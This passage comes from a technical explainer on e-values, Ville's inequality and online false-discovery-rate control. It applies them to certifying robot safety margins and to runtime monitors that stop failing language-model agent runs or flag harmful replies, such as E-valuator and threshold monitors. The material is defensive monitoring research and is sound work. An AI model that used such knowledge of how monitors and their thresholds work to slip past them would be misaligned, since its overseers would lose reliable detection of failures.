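| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

The chance of a false positive is 37% for a hundred looks, well below the 99.4% for a hundred independent tests, because each look reuses the data from all the earlier patients, so neighbouring looks usually agree. But with no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with the first simple table of such figures.

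Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

The last column of the table shows Pocock's remedy, a stricter level at every look. For ten looks, this level is about twice Bonferroni's 0.5% because it accounts for the overlap in the data. Pocock applied the five-look level of 1.58% to a lymphoma trial in which the final comparison had a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single test, but it is above the five-look level, so the trial was inconclusive.

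The investigators have to decide in advance how many times they will check the data. A monitor that checks a robot at every step makes 200 checks per run, and it may have to work without a known end time.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test for factory quality control that allows a look after every observation. It is the test that D'Argenio and colleagues used in their search for dangerous schedulers. The engineers choose two specific hypotheses, for example that robot 3's violation probability is 0.001 (unsafe) or 0.0001 (safe). After each run, they multiply a running ratio by the probability of the result if the robot is safe, divided by its probability if the robot is unsafe:

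- A clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
- A violation multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

The ratio starts at 1, and the engineers certify the robot if it reaches 20. This takes 3,327 clean runs, compared with 2,995 in the ordinary test. Each violation adds about 2,560 runs to the number needed but doesn't end the test. If the true violation probability is 0.0001, the robot is certain to pass eventually, after about 4,470 runs on average, whereas it had a 74% chance of passing the ordinary test.

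Wald's full version also has a lower limit, at which the engineers stop testing without certifying the agent. Without a lower limit, the upper limit for an error level of α is 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

Wald's ratio is an example of an *e-value*, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. For a robot exactly at the limit, the expected factor per run is

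0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,

and for a more dangerous robot it is lower. An e-value of 20 or more can occur at most one time in 20 under the null hypothesis, because otherwise its average would be above 1. This is *Markov's inequality*, and it covers a single look.

An *e-process* is a running e-value that stays valid no matter when one chooses to stop testing. The simplest way to build one is to start at 1 and multiply by a new factor at each step. Under the null hypothesis, each factor must have an expected value of at most 1, given everything that has happened so far. The steps can therefore depend on each other, as a robot's steps do.

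*Ville's inequality* limits the chance that such a process ever reaches a threshold:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine that the engineers freeze the evidence the first time it reaches 1/α. Freezing is a way of stopping, so the expected value of the frozen evidence is still at most 1. If the evidence reaches 1/α, its frozen value is at least 1/α. The probability of reaching 1/α, multiplied by 1/α, therefore can't exceed 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

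The threshold for an e-process is 20 whether the run has 200 steps or 200,000, whereas Bonferroni's correction for 200 steps would require a p-value of 0.00025 at some step. The e-process threshold can stay fixed because the engineers are testing one hypothesis with accumulating data, so they can't use it to make a separate claim about each of the 200 steps.

The bound is exact only if the evidence never jumps past the threshold, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. This hardly matters for robot 3, because a clean run raises the ratio by less than 0.1%. If the robot is exactly at the limit, the chance of a false certificate is therefore between 4.995% and 5%. When a single step can raise the ratio by more, a lower threshold may be enough. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives one threshold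 that is valid at every time and a more powerful one for engineers who fix the number of steps in advance.

### Certifying a safety margin while the robot moves

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) apply this method to a robot whose model of its own movements is slightly wrong. The robot has a *control barrier function*, whose value is at least zero in safe positions. In the warehouse, this function could be the distance to the nearest object minus half a metre.

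At each step, the controller allows this number to shrink by no more than a set fraction. If the robot has one metre to spare and the fraction is 20%, it must keep at least 80 centimetres. Because the model may be wrong, the controller adds a margin. With a margin of 10 centimetres, it chooses only actions that the model predicts will leave at least 90 centimetres. The robot stays safe as long as the real distance is never below the prediction by more than the margin.

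A wide margin is safe but slows the robot down, so Trakas and colleagues start with a margin they know is wide enough and test smaller ones during the run. The null hypothesis for each smaller margin is that, at every step, the shortfall has at least a 10% chance of exceeding that margin.

In the worked example, a good step, on which the shortfall stays within the margin, multiplies the evidence by 1.05. A bad step multiplies it by 0.55. If each step has exactly a 10% chance of being bad, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. At an error level of 0.05, the threshold is 20, and 62 good steps in a row are enough to reach it, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. One bad step along the way adds 13 steps to the total.

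These factors come from the formula 1 + λ(0.1 − Z), where Z is 1 after a bad step and 0 after a good one. The *gain* λ, here 0.5, sets how much each step changes the evidence. The table compares three gains, and its last column is calculated from a bound that Trakas and colleagues prove.

| Gain | Factor after a good step | Factor after a bad step | Good steps in a row to pass 20 | Average steps if the true risk is 5% |
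|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 152 | At most 340 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 62 | At most 185 |
| 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 29 | Usually never passes |

The highest gain amounts to an ordinary test that requires 29 good steps and no bad ones, because a single bad step permanently erases the evidence. If the true risk is 8%, a gain of 0.5 is also too high and the evidence shrinks on average, but a gain of 0.2 still eventually certifies the margin. Since the engineers don't know the risk, Trakas and colleagues run several gains in parallel and average the evidence. The average of e-processes is also an e-process.

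### Several margins at one error level

Trakas and colleagues prove that testing ten margins does not require the usual correction, because the margins are in order of size. The correction would raise the threshold from 20 to 200. With a gain of 0.5, a certificate would then take 109 good steps instead of 62.

A shortfall that exceeds a 10-centimetre margin also exceeds a 5-centimetre one, so the larger margin never has more bad steps and the evidence for it is always at least as high. Suppose 5 and 10 centimetres are both too small and 15 is enough. If the test wrongly certifies 5 centimetres, the evidence for 10 has also reached 20. The test can therefore certify an inadequate margin only if the evidence for the largest inadequate margin reaches 20, which happens with probability at most 0.05.

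The largest inadequate margin can change during a run. If the floor becomes less slippery, 10 centimetres may become adequate, so that 5 centimetres is now the largest inadequate margin. The proof tracks the evidence for the largest margin that has been inadequate at every step so far. It only ever switches to a smaller margin, which has no more evidence than the larger one. Switching therefore can't increase the evidence, and Ville's inequality still applies.

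The same argument wouldn't work for four different robots, because a bad step for robot 1 doesn't imply one for robot 3.

### When the risk rises later

A certificate of this kind shows only that the risk was below the limit at some step before the evidence reached the threshold. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated share prices, where the "margin" is a daily loss and the risk limit is 5%. The test certified a loss of 2.3% on day 725, when the risk of exceeding it was below 5%, but the risk later rose above 5% again.

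The controller therefore leaves a buffer. If the real limit on the risk is 30%, it tests margins against a limit of 25%. It then calculates how much the risk could have risen since the test, given how much the robot's position and actions have changed and how much the disturbances may have. It uses the tested margin only while this possible rise is at most 5 percentage points, and otherwise returns to the wide margin. The engineers have to know or estimate how fast the risk can rise, and the guarantee fails if they underestimate it.

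Old certificates become less useful as the robot moves on, so the controller starts a new set of tests at regular intervals. Each set is another chance of error. To keep the total at α, the r-th set gets an error level of

α / (2.11 × (r + 1) × ln²(r + 1)).

These levels add up to α however many sets there are. They shrink quickly, but the evidence grows exponentially, so the number of good steps required rises slowly. With α = 0.05 and a gain of 0.5, the first set needs 76 good steps in a row, the tenth needs 162, and the hundredth needs about 234.

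### Results in a simulated maze

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze with a risk limit of 30% per step. They tried five settings of the method, each with four ways of calculating how much the risk could rise, and ran each combination 200 times. The risk of the margin in use did not exceed 30% in any run. The highest share of runs with a false certificate was 2.5%, in a setting that allowed 20%.

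They also tested two earlier methods, adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, which are designed so that bad steps make up 30% of the total over time. The risk went above 30% at some step in 99.5% of runs with the first method and 65.5% with the second. Neither method guarantees a limit at every step, so the comparison mostly shows how much such a limit differs from an average over time.

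How much the robot benefited depended on how rising risk was calculated. In the first setting, the most detailed calculation reduced the average margin to 52% of the safe margin and the mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. Quantile tracking achieved almost the same, with a 50% margin and a time of 51.2 seconds. With the simplest calculation, the margin stayed at 97% and the robot saved almost no time.

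A 30% risk at each step is far too high for a claim about a whole run. Trakas and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe area, but at this risk the bound reaches 100% within ten steps of the first possible certificate. The real chance is lower, because a bad step doesn't necessarily take the robot out of the safe area. In the warehouse, a useful bound would allow at most a 5% chance of any bad step in a 200-step run, which requires a risk of about 0.026% per step. Certifying that takes at least 11,700 good steps, or about 59 complete runs.

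### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A monitor can also collect evidence against safety. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a safety certificate learned from data by a neural network still holds in use. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the robot's position that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe area. Its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. By the same reasoning as in Ville's inequality, a robot that starts where B is 0.02 then has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe area.

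A learned function may break the last condition, especially if the surroundings change. Cao and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the condition holds. At each step they multiply the evidence by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ depends only on earlier steps. If B keeps rising, the evidence grows, and the alarm sounds at 1/α. The monitor needs no calibration runs, because the null hypothesis itself limits the expected factor to 1.

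The choice of λ matters more for a monitor than for a certificate, because a long period of good behaviour can shrink the evidence and delay a later alarm. Suppose a monitor tests whether the chance of a bad step is at most 10%, multiplying its evidence by 0.95 after a good step and by 1.45 after a bad one. Nine bad steps in a row set off the alarm at the start of a run, but after 100 good steps it takes 22. Cao and colleagues avoid this by basing λ mainly on recent changes and setting it to zero when B has been falling, which leaves the evidence unchanged.

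*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses a similar rule to detect when a camera has lost the object it was following. The null hypothesis is that the expected tracking quality is above a set level. Because nobody marks the object's true position during use, one version measures quality by the tracker's own confidence. The limit on false alarms then applies to that confidence rather than to the tracker's accuracy, and a tracker that confidently follows the wrong person may never set off the alarm.

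Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change over a run of K steps. At step t it is

a^(K − t)/α,

where a is a "patience" parameter. If a is above 1, early alarms need stronger evidence and the false alarm limit still holds. This can only delay or prevent alarms, compared with a constant threshold. If a is below 1, alarms come sooner but the limit is looser. With 400 steps, α = 0.05 and a starting threshold about 63% lower than usual, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 13.6%. Cao and colleagues show that no fixed schedule can dip below 1/α and keep the error level for every e-process.

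The monitor was tested on two simulated systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points. With the constant threshold, the false alarm rate at the worst starting point was 0.9% on one system and zero on the other, well below the 5% limit. On a third system, whose certificate was invalid, the monitor raised alarms in more than 5% of simulations at 79% of the starting points. The ratio of B to its starting value is also a valid e-process, but monitoring that ratio instead raised alarms in more than 5% of simulations at only 24% of the starting points.

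They then tried the monitor on a robot arm with a pretrained policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They added faults, such as rotating its commands or pushing its hand, and stopped the arm at the first alarm. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted area in 83 of 180 runs. With the monitor, it did so in 19 runs using the impatient threshold with α = 0.1, and in 40 using the constant threshold. The false alarm limit for the impatient threshold at this α is about 27%, and none of its runs without faults had an alarm.

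Most of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. Stopping the arm didn't raise its task completion rate, which was about 6% with or without the monitor. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the policy, the arm completed 56% of its tasks and left the area in only one run.

An alarm here means that the certificate is wrong, which is not always a sign of danger. In one simulation, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and 47% of runs had an alarm, although the system never left its safe area.

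### Stopping language-model agents that will fail

Agents built on language models also work in steps, such as searching the web, running code or writing part of a proof. A second model, the *verifier*, can score each step by how likely the agent is to succeed. Stopping a run early saves computing time, but it is a false alarm if the run would have succeeded.

Accurate scores don't limit false alarms by themselves. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 9,900 of 10,000 runs have a score of 0.005 and the other 100 have a score of 0.5. Each score is the run's true probability of success, so about 50 runs succeed in each group. An operator who stops every run that scores below 0.01 therefore loses about half of the successful runs, rather than the 1% they might expect.

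E-valuator, the method they propose, turns the scores into evidence against the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. The evidence at each step is a *density ratio*:

(probability of the scores so far among failed runs) / (probability of the scores so far among successful runs).

If both probabilities were known exactly, this ratio would be an e-process, and its expected logarithm would grow faster than that of any other e-process when the run is going to fail. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs. For each step, they train a simple classifier to predict the chance of failure from the scores so far, then multiply the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of success. If the agent succeeds in 60% of runs overall and the classifier gives a 90% chance of failure, the evidence is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

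Errors in this estimate can raise the expected value above 1, and then a threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from the successful runs in a second group, much as conformal calibration does. Each run's score is the highest evidence it reached at any step, and the threshold is the lowest of these scores that keeps the false alarm rate to at most α with confidence 1 − δ. The guarantee covers runs of varying length and holds even if the estimated density ratio is badly wrong, though the monitor will then miss more failures.

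A finite threshold requires at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

successful runs, rounded up. For α = δ = 0.05 that is 59, the same number as for a conformal bound with 95% confidence. The chance of a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets, can then be as high as α + δ, or 10%. To keep the total at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues give nine tenths of it to α and one tenth to δ, which takes 116 successful runs. An agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time would need about 460 runs for this step alone.

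The method kept the false alarm rate within the limit on all six sets of problems tested, three in mathematics and three in question answering. No other method that stayed within the limit caught more failures. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
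| Density ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Density ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The second method used a threshold of 1/α at every step before the last and a random, lower threshold at the last step. This is valid when the density ratio is exact, but the method exceeded its false alarm limit on four of the six sets. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratio are the likely cause.

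On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator reduced computation to 84% of the original amount. It also reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven.

### Is a single threshold enough?

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a much simpler monitor did about as well. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, set using past runs. One version limits the false alarm rate on average over calibration sets, and the other limits it with high confidence for the particular calibration set in use. Neither needs a density ratio or a classifier for each step.

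They compared these monitors with E-valuator on MATH problems, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and on FineHarm, a set of single replies that may be harmful. On MATH, the simple monitor with high confidence caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught the most failures in the conversations, and the simple monitors caught the most on FineHarm. The simple monitors raised alarms earlier on all three tasks. On MATH, they did so after about half of the solution.

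Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult failures late in the run looks slower, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones. They report that on MATH, when they counted both versions of E-valuator, it caught more wrong solutions but caught them much later.

One of those versions uses the exact threshold of 1/α with the estimated density ratio. When the language model Mistral-7B was solving the problems, this version caught the most failures at the strict false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, but only by exceeding both limits. Together with the four failures that Sadhuka and colleagues found, this is a good reason not to rely on Ville's threshold when the evidence comes from an estimated ratio. The monitors built by Trakas and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues don't have this problem, because their factors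 follow directly from the null hypothesis.

In the HotpotQA table, the calibrated raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator, even though it is almost the same as the simple monitor with high confidence. The verifiers may explain the difference. On HotpotQA, a general-purpose language model gave its estimates in words, while Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to check mathematical steps. If a score is already reliable at each step, combining it with earlier scores adds less.

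An operator may care more about missed failures than about false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues show how to use past failed runs to choose a threshold that limits missed failures. They write that E-valuator can't do this, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that one can swap the two hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the run will fail. Strong evidence against that hypothesis would then clear the run to continue. Such a monitor could clear good runs early, but it would have no equally early signal for stopping bad ones.

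The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the specialist verifier with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, all the monitors caught far fewer wrong solutions. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

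## Monitoring many agents with no fixed end

Trakas and colleagues could test several margins for one robot at a single threshold of 20, but tests of different robots need a correction. The simplest correction keeps a separate e-process for each of K robots and raises the threshold from 1/α to K/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an unsafe robot's e-process ever reaches K/α is at most α/K. By the union bound, the probability of ever certifying any unsafe robot is at most α, however long the robots run.

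Suppose again that a good step multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a bad one by 0.55. At α = 0.05, one robot needs 62 good steps in a row, four robots need 90 each, and a hundred need 156 each. Making the fleet ten times larger adds about 47 steps per robot.

### The e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Engineers who can accept a few false certificates can lower these thresholds. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. The procedure sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(kα). The k tests with the largest e-values get a certificate.

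The table applies this to the four robots after 95 steps, at α = 0.05.

| Robot | Bad steps | Evidence | Fixed threshold (80) | e-Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 103 | Pass | Pass (80) |
| 2 | 1 | 54 | Fail | Pass (40) |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | Fail | Pass (26.7) |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | Fail | Fail (20) |

If all the robots keep having good steps, robot 3 will pass after seven more. With the fixed threshold it would need 35 more.

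The proof starts from the certification threshold. If the procedure issues R certificates, every certified robot has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each false certificate makes up 1/R of the list, which is therefore at most α/K times that robot's e-value. An unsafe robot's e-value averages at most 1, so each unsafe robot adds at most α/K to the FDR, and K₀ unsafe robots add at most αK₀/K. Averages add even when the robots depend on each other, so the bound holds under any dependence.

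Since 1/e is a valid p-value for any e-value e, the procedure is Benjamini–Hochberg applied to these p-values. It doesn't need the positive dependence or stricter α that Benjamini–Hochberg needs with ordinary p-values, because an e-value must meet a stricter condition than a p-value. The tradeoff is lower power. The e-process needs 62 good steps in a row, while a test of fixed length needs 29. Wang and Ramdas show how to recover some of the lost power by multiplying the e-values by a "boosting" factor, often between 1.3 and 10, but this requires knowing their distribution under the null hypothesis.

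Small errors in the e-values do limited harm. If an unsafe robot's e-value can average 1.2 instead of 1, the FDR limit rises from 5% to 6%.

The engineers may drop robots after seeing the evidence, as long as they still count all K robots in the thresholds. If they take robot 2 off the list because of a camera fault, robot 4 becomes the second of two on the list, and its threshold rises from 26.7 to 40. Its evidence is 28, so it loses its certificate too.

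### When one robot's data reveal another's future

*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) points out that this guarantee requires all the e-processes to be valid for the same shared record of information. An e-process built from robot 3's data alone is valid if the engineers decide when to stop by looking only at that data, but it may not be valid if they also look at robot 1's.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) give an example with a fair coin in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. The evidence against fairness starts at 1, and each toss multiplies it by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. A second data stream shows each toss one step early. Someone who watches both streams can stop after the first toss if the second will be tails, and otherwise stop after the second. The final evidence is then 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages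 1.25 although the coin is fair.

In the warehouse, robot 3 might follow robot 1 down an aisle, one step behind. If robot 1 slips on a patch of oil and engineers stop the test at that moment, robot 3's evidence will not include the bad step it was about to take.

The fixed threshold of K/α still works here, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that robot 3's evidence ever reaches it. The e-Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee no longer holds, and Wang and colleagues note that the FDR could be as high as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the target, the same factor as for p-values with unknown dependence. With a 5% target, that is 10.4% for four robots and 26% for a hundred.

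They also give a condition that prevents the problem, which is that the next factor for each unsafe robot must still average at most 1 given everything recorded so far on every robot. Two robots can slip at the same moment without violating this condition. The engineers could build it into the null hypothesis by calling a robot unsafe only if its risk is at least 10% at every step, whatever has just happened elsewhere on the floor. But fewer robots would then count as unsafe, so a certificate would be a weaker guarantee of safety.

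If the condition is in doubt, Wang and colleagues suggest shrinking the evidence, for instance by replacing its highest value so far, M, with √M − 1. The reduced value reaches 20 when M reaches 441, which takes 125 good steps instead of 62. Dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, as Benjamini and Yekutieli do for p-values, takes fewer good steps here. If all four robots have the same record, they pass after 77.

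### Why rare false alarms are not enough

A monitor may have to run for months before a hazard appears. The traditional measure of such a monitor is its *average run length*, the average time until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. A quality engineer might accept one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove that this standard conflicts with controlling the FDR and the FWER. If the average run length is finite, a monitor on a perfectly safe floor is certain to raise an alarm eventually. If the engineers stop at the first alarm, every robot it flags is safe, so both error rates are 1. A longer average run length only delays this. Keeping the FDR below 5% at every fixed step doesn't prevent it, because the step at which the engineers look depends on when the alarm occurs.

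E-processes avoid the conflict because, with a threshold of K/α, they have at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm. However, they can be very slow to detect a hazard after a long safe period.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, which they call *error over patience*. They divide the error rate by the expected monitoring time:

error over patience = (error rate when monitoring stops) / (expected number of steps until it stops),

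and take the highest value over all stopping rules with a finite expected time and all the times at which hazards might begin. If this is at most α, the error rate is at most αB for any stopping rule that takes B steps or fewer on average. Engineers with an error budget q should therefore set

α = q/B.

For q = 0.05 and B = 2,000 steps, α is 0.000025. When the error rate is the FDR, this value of α also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, or 40,000 steps. If the engineers end up monitoring for 20,000 steps on average, the limit on the error rate is 50%.

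The evidence comes from *e-detectors*, which may average as much as the number of steps so far when the null hypothesis is true, whereas an e-process averages at most 1. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* detector starts at zero and, at each step, adds 1 and then multiplies the total by that step's factor. This is the same as starting a new e-process at every step and summing them, so if a hazard begins late, the e-process that starts with it is not lowered by the earlier safe steps. *CUSUM*, a common alternative, keeps only the largest of these e-processes.

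For each of four robots, the table compares a single e-process with a Shiryaev–Roberts detector. As in the earlier monitoring example, a good step multiplies the evidence by 0.95 and a bad step multiplies it by 1.45. The threshold is 80 for the e-process and 80B = 160,000 for the detector, with B = 2,000.

| Good steps before the hazard | Bad steps in a row to set off the e-process | Bad steps in a row to set off the detector |
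|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 100 | 26 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 24 |

Engineers who want an ordinary error guarantee at any stopping time can instead give the e-process that starts at step j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). These weights sum to 1, so the weighted total is still an e-process. After 1,000 good steps, it would take 41 bad ones to set off the alarm.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine e-detectors in two ways. Their e-d-Bonferroni procedure flags every robot whose detector reaches K/α, which limits the expected number of false alarms. Their e-d-BH procedure uses the threshold K/(αr) for the robot at rank r, as in e-Benjamini–Hochberg, and limits the FDR. Both limits are relative to the expected monitoring time, and both require the same condition about shared information as before. They apply only to the robots flagged when monitoring stops, not to every robot flagged earlier.

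### How the detectors performed

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of bell-curve readings for up to 400 steps, with q = 0.05. In some simulations, the average reading rose by half a standard deviation in 10 or 50 of the streams.

When no streams changed, each of their procedures raised a false first alarm in 2.7% of runs. Gandy and Lau's 2013 method controls the FDR at each fixed step. Its FDR was about 5% at steps 100, 200 and 400, but stopping at the first alarm raised it to 91%. Dividing the method's error level by 400 lowered the FDR at the first alarm to 0.4%. After 50 streams changed, this adjusted version took about 39 steps to raise its first alarm, compared with 29 for e-d-BH.

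They then measured how long it took to flag 80% of the changed streams at once, when the changes began at step 101.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 safe steps | Steps to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to flag 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| A separate detector for each stream, with no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |

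The advantage of e-d-BH grows with the number of changed streams because each stream it flags lowers the threshold for the rest. With four robots, the threshold can't fall below a quarter of its starting value, so the advantage would be smaller.

If the alarm only has to stop all work on the floor, it doesn't need to identify a robot, and pooling the evidence from all the robots is faster. In a test where 25 of 50 streams changed slightly, three pooling methods raised an alarm after 8 or 9 steps on average, compared with 27 for e-d-BH. All had an average run length of about 1,000 steps. When only five streams changed, the pooling methods took 34 to 44 steps and e-d-BH took 44.

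### Robots that join and leave

A real fleet changes as robots break down and new ones arrive. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, propose a method called SHEREF for sensors that can join and leave. At each step t, it does the following:

1. Update the Shiryaev–Roberts detector of every active sensor.
2. Divide each detector by t. The detector of an unchanged sensor averages at most t, so the result is an e-value.
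3. Apply e-Benjamini–Hochberg, taking K as the largest number of sensors that can be active at once.

A warehouse with room for four robots would use K = 4 even if a thousand different robots worked there over the years. The proof adds up the average evidence of all unchanged sensors. At most K sensors are active at any step, so this total grows by at most K per step, and dividing it by t gives at most K.

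The method requires a model of the readings before and after a change, given the past. The choice of sensors to activate can depend on past data and alarms but not on future readings. The printed formula for the e-value doesn't quite match the proof. The formula gives a new sensor credit for the steps before it joined, while the running update in the proof starts the sensor at zero. Engineers should use the update, because with the formula they could push the total above K by repeatedly replacing the sensors with the least evidence.

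Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active sensors over 30 steps and replaced each flagged sensor with a new one. Each change raised a sensor's readings by three units, and the noise had a standard deviation of about one. With a 5% target, SHEREF's FDR never exceeded 0.5%. Across all steps, 24% of the sensors it left unflagged had already changed, compared with 36% and 54% for two earlier methods. A boosted version reduced this share to 15%, with an FDR of up to 4.5%, but its guarantee requires readings that are independent over time and positively dependent between sensors.

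SHEREF's FDR guarantee applies separately at each fixed step, so it doesn't cover stopping at the first alarm or a combined list of all the sensors flagged so far. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's test with 100 streams, SHEREF took 68 steps to flag 80% of the 50 changed streams, nine fewer steps than e-d-BH. When no streams changed, its FDR was 0.15% at step 400 but 5.9% at the first alarm, slightly above the 5% target.

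### An endless series of new versions

The engineers may also have to certify every new version of the robots' software. Each version adds a null hypothesis, "this version is unsafe", and nobody knows how many versions there will be, so the engineers can't divide α by the number of tests. Instead, they can fix shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1, such as γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), and test version t at level αγₜ. By the union bound, the chance of ever certifying an unsafe version is at most α. For a violation limit of 0.001, version 1 needs 3,688 clean runs, version 10 needs 7,693 and version 100 needs 12,210.

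*Online FDR control* allows looser tests after earlier successes. In *alpha-investing*, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, each test uses part of an error budget, and each rejection (here, a certificate) restores some of it. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two later versions. LORD++ keeps the sum of the tests' error levels, divided by the number of rejections, at or below α. If α is 0.05, the levels can add up to 0.5 after ten certificates. SAFFRON counts a test's level toward the sum only if its p-value is above a cutoff, so tests with strong evidence use none of the budget. If the cutoff is 0.5, each level it counts is doubled.

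Both methods need p-values that are independent or positively dependent. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 500 correlated tests, SAFFRON's FDR rose far above the 5% target. LORD++ stayed below it, though it has no guarantee for such data. Software versions that share a simulator and most of their code would also give dependent results.

The *e-LOND* method uses e-values and allows any dependence. If the engineers have already issued R certificates, they certify version t when its e-value is at least

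1/(αγₜ(R + 1)).

Version 10 needs an e-value of 220 to pass if all nine earlier versions passed, and 2,200 if none did. The proof is almost the same as for e-Benjamini–Hochberg, with the shares γₜ in place of 1/K.

e-LOND fixes its shares of the budget in advance, so they can't respond to test results. Zhang and colleagues' two methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, instead use a fraction of the remaining budget for each test, raising the fraction after a failed test and lowering it after a certificate. Used budget is never restored, but a certificate still makes later tests easier through the factor R + 1. Both methods had more power than e-LOND in the simulations. They require the slightly stronger condition that the e-value of an unsafe version averages at most 1 given all the earlier decisions.

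A long series of failures can use up nearly the whole budget, after which hardly any version could pass. Researchers call this *alpha-death*. One remedy is to give old decisions less weight in the FDR. If each decision loses 1% of its weight with every new test, a certificate issued 100 tests ago counts 37% as much as a new one. The guarantee then applies mainly to recent certificates.

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) improves e-LOND in two ways. The *closed* version checks every possible set of true null hypotheses and uses the loosest threshold this allows. It took about an hour for 3,000 tests. The *donation* version passes spare evidence from earlier tests to the next one, and took milliseconds. Both versions allow any dependence between tests and limit the average of the highest share of false entries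 the list ever reaches, so the engineers can stop whenever they like, including at the first certificate.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on records of New York taxi demand, testing each half-hour for unusual demand. The data set marks periods around known events such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. Plain e-LOND made 8 detections inside the marked periods, the closed version made 10 and the donation version made 16. The marks don't cover every real anomaly, so these counts don't show how many detections were false. Zhang and colleagues had reported 33 discoveries for e-LOND, 46 for e-SAFFRON and 47 for e-LORD on the same records, with 6% to 9% of detections outside the marked periods. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, since even the counts for plain e-LOND differ.

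Donated evidence is risky for safety certificates. In the donation version, the threshold for version t is

(1 − α(R + 1)W) / (αγₜ(R + 1)),

where W is the total donated evidence. Each earlier test can add at most its share γ to W. Suppose the first 20 versions all met e-LOND's ordinary thresholds at α = 0.05, with the shares above. Then R is 20 and W is 20/21, so the threshold for version 21 is exactly zero and the method would certify it without any evidence. The FDR guarantee allows this because one false certificate among 21 is only 4.8%. With fixed shares and no credit for earlier certificates, version 21 would need 9,127 clean runs.

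## How the guarantee is lost, and how to check for it

The guarantees described so far hold only if the engineers decide what to test before they see the results, count their data correctly, and use the robots as they tested them. A mistake in any of these steps doesn't change the error level printed on the certificate, so an invalid certificate can look just like a valid one.

### Choosing the best of many plans

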